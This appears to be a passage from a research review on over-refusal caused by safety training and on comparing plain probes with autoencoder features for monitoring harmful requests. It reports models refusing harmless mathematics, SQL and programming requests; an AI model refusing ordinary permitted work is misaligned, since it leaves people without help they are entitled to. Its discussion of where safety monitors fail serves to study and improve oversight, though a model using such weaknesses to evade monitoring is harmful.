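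Sets like OR-Bench-Hard consist of requests that are likely to be refused, so refusal rates on them are a poor guide to everyday use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open models on 100,000 real chat requests, some of which may have deserved a refusal. Rates can be far higher in a sensitive field. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused 20% of biology requests written to be legitimate research questions, and three of the models refused more than half. The subject alone could have caused some of these refusals, even without an ambiguous word in the request.

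### Refusals without an ambiguous word

Safety training can teach a model to associate refusal with harmless phrases that appear in harmful requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these phrases refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. A model trained to refuse a request for help with a fraudulent video may start refusing requests that contain "create a video" or even "Can you help me", neither of which is ambiguous in the way "shoot" is.

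In one test, researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. One resulting request was for a legal and secure way to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B refused fewer than 4% of these harmless requests before safety training and 71% after it. When GPT-4o rewrote the requests to be much less similar to the training examples, the refusal rate fell to 45%.

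Xue and colleagues also tried two kinds of harmless training data alongside the harmful requests. One was about 22,000 general instructions, and the other was 248 examples built from the refusal triggers. They then measured refusals of school mathematics problems and questions about SQL, a database language:

| Model and test | Before safety training | With general data | With trigger-based data |
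|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3, SQL | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5, mathematics | 0% | 30.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, SQL | 0% | 74.1% | 0.8% |

They point out that "inject", "drop" and "execute" are ordinary terms in SQL but sound dangerous elsewhere. Confusing the two senses might therefore explain some of the SQL refusals, but it can hardly explain why Llama refused almost every mathematics problem.

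These rates are not estimates for commercial chatbots. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of ordinary fine-tuning, Llama refused no mathematics problems and only 2.1% of the SQL questions, even with the general data. They also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Jordan found that this kind of search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two judge models agreed that only 20.9% of its responses were refusals. The model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. But an error of that size could not produce a jump from 0% to 96%.

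A model may refuse a request containing an ambiguous word even though it has represented the right sense. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process, saying it could not help with "illegal or harmful activities". Another version, trained to reflect on requests before answering, correctly described this one as a programming operation, so the information needed to understand "kill" was available to the same base model.

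In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) got a similar improvement by changing only the answers in the safety training data. Most of these answers open with a stock apology and then explain what is wrong with the request. With the apology removed, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of safe XSTest requests instead of 39%, and Mistral-7B answered 75% instead of 49%. Both versions of each model started from the same weights and trained on the same requests, so better sense separation from pretraining can't explain the gain. Fine-tuning might still have changed the separation. Testing this would require reading the sense of "kill" from the hidden states on refused requests. The same missing test leaves the link between sense separation and errors of understanding unproven.

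### Plain probes and autoencoder features

A monitor for the violent sense of "shoot" can use a plain probe trained on the whole hidden state or a probe trained only on autoencoder features. The plain probe has performed better in most direct comparisons, even though a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, using 113 yes/no tasks, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. Probes on autoencoder features beat the plain methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. They also had no advantage on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. Their share of wins rose to 19.6% when they could use the whole text instead of just its last token, but fell to 8.7% once the plain probes could too.

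One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature automatically labeled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for English, but the feature responded to the English wording rather than the meaning. The same failure would make a monitor for "shoot" unreliable.

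At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested probes for harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. The test included harmless requests that look harmful, such as those that only ask the model to put an alarming text into capital letters. A plain probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on new kinds of data. Probes with about 20 autoencoder features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new data. When the team trained a plain probe on hidden states rebuilt by the autoencoder, its AUROC on new data was 0.04 to 0.05 lower, so the autoencoder had discarded useful information.

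Other comparisons support the same conclusion. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model's activations show that a question is answerable. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used a probe to detect malicious prompts from datasets outside its training data. *ObserverBench* (2026) tested monitors for attacks.

| Source | Measure | Plain probe | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
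| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* | Accuracy, familiar data | about 0.9 | about 0.8 |
| Fomin | AUROC, unseen datasets | 0.912 | 0.838 |
| *ObserverBench* | AUROC | 0.983 | 0.953 |

The difference of 0.03 in the last row can mean many more false alarms. Suppose two monitors with those results each caught 90 of the 100 violent messages in the invented example. If the scores they gave to messages were normally distributed with equal spread, the plain probe would raise about 430 false alarms and the feature probe about 1,370.

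Neither AUROC comparison is perfectly even. Fomin took the plain activations from layer 31 and the features from layer 27, although plain activations from layer 27 worked about as well. In *ObserverBench*, the autoencoder processed text unlike its training data, and about 115 features were active at a time instead of the expected 240. *SAE-Audit* (2026) provides a counterexample from medicine, where a probe on named autoencoder features predicted the outcomes of clinical trials as accurately as a plain probe on the same layer.

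Plain probes can learn to recognise the dataset rather than the danger. Fomin's plain probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when they came from different ones. Autoencoder features did not prevent this, since 28% to 44% of the most important ones were useful only because of particular datasets in the training data.

### Known and unknown concepts

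In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. To detect a known concept, such as violence, researchers can train a probe on labelled examples, and it learns the best direction directly. In discovery, researchers have only an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline, and want to know which concepts predict it. An autoencoder gives them a long list of candidates.

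An unreliable feature also does less damage in discovery than in monitoring, where every message it misses goes undetected. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, the researcher can label the headlines for that topic and check, so the feature is useful even if it missed some of them.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives some support for this distinction. Its detectors learned only from safe text and flagged whatever looked unusual. For models with at least 8 billion parameters, switching from plain activations to autoencoder features raised the average AUROC of one such method from 0.692 to 0.806. Features can therefore help when no examples of unsafe text are available. However, a detector with an AUROC of 0.806 would still raise far too many false alarms if unsafe text were rare.

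Researchers disagree about how much the detection failures count against autoencoders. In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks argued that even a perfect set of features might not make a probe generalise better, and that these experiments therefore don't test whether features represent concepts cleanly. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding to include or exclude particular features. For example, someone could exclude a feature for the word "shoot" and keep one for violence. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar by having a language model rank features by relevance. For "living room", keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on French text by just 0.024.

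The violent sense of "shoot" is a known concept with plenty of examples, so it makes sense to start with a plain probe. Autoencoder features could still help explain the probe's false alarms. Smith and colleagues used a feature for question marks to discover that all the questions in their data were in the harmless group, and they corrected this before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues used a punctuation feature to find a similar flaw, but they could also find it by checking which ordinary text a plain probe responded to most.

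### How to test a sense monitor

No published study appears to have tested a monitor specifically on word senses. XSTest uses homonyms to test whether a chatbot answers a prompt, and the DeepMind requests are harmless because of the instruction around the text, not because a word has another sense. The closest evidence on senses comes from the CoarseWSD-20 experiment, where eight features per sense identified the right sense less often than the full hidden state did. However, that experiment used nouns such as "bank" and "java", which have no dangerous sense.

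A fair test of a probe for violent senses would use words such as "shoot", "execute" and "shot", each in many messages with the violent sense and many with a non-violent one. It would label sense and danger separately, so that a news report about a shooting counts as violent but not dangerous. It would also keep some words out of training. If a probe trained on "execute" and "shot" also works on "shoot", it has learned something about violence in general. If it fails, it may have memorised the words that usually appear near each training word.

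Where the monitor reads the message also matters. In "Where can I shoot a good photo?", the cue comes after "shoot", so a monitor for a left-to-right model should read the end of the message or combine all its tokens. By contrast, when Bajwa and Poesio trained a probe for deception, they had to exclude the instruction that told the model to be honest or deceptive, because the probe could have read the answer from those words.

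*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) applies three checks to probes for harmful input that would suit a sense monitor:

- Replace words with synonyms. A monitor for senses should give "photograph the bride" nearly the same score as "shoot the bride" in a message about a wedding album.
- Train a second probe on the starting embeddings alone. If it does as well, the monitor is using the list of words in the message and doesn't need the model's later layers.
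- Shuffle the training labels. The AUROC should then fall to about 0.5, or information is leaking from the test data.

In *Latent Safety Probes*, a probe passes the synonym check if its AUROC changes by no more than 15 points. That limit is too loose for detecting a rare danger, because even a three-point difference can add many false alarms.

The test should therefore report false alarms per 10,000 messages at a threshold chosen on separate data. It should compare the plain probe and the feature probe with a keyword filter and a small language model that reads the text. It should also include many harmless messages, because a monitor that raises no false alarms on 1,000 of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%, or about 30 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless messages in the example.
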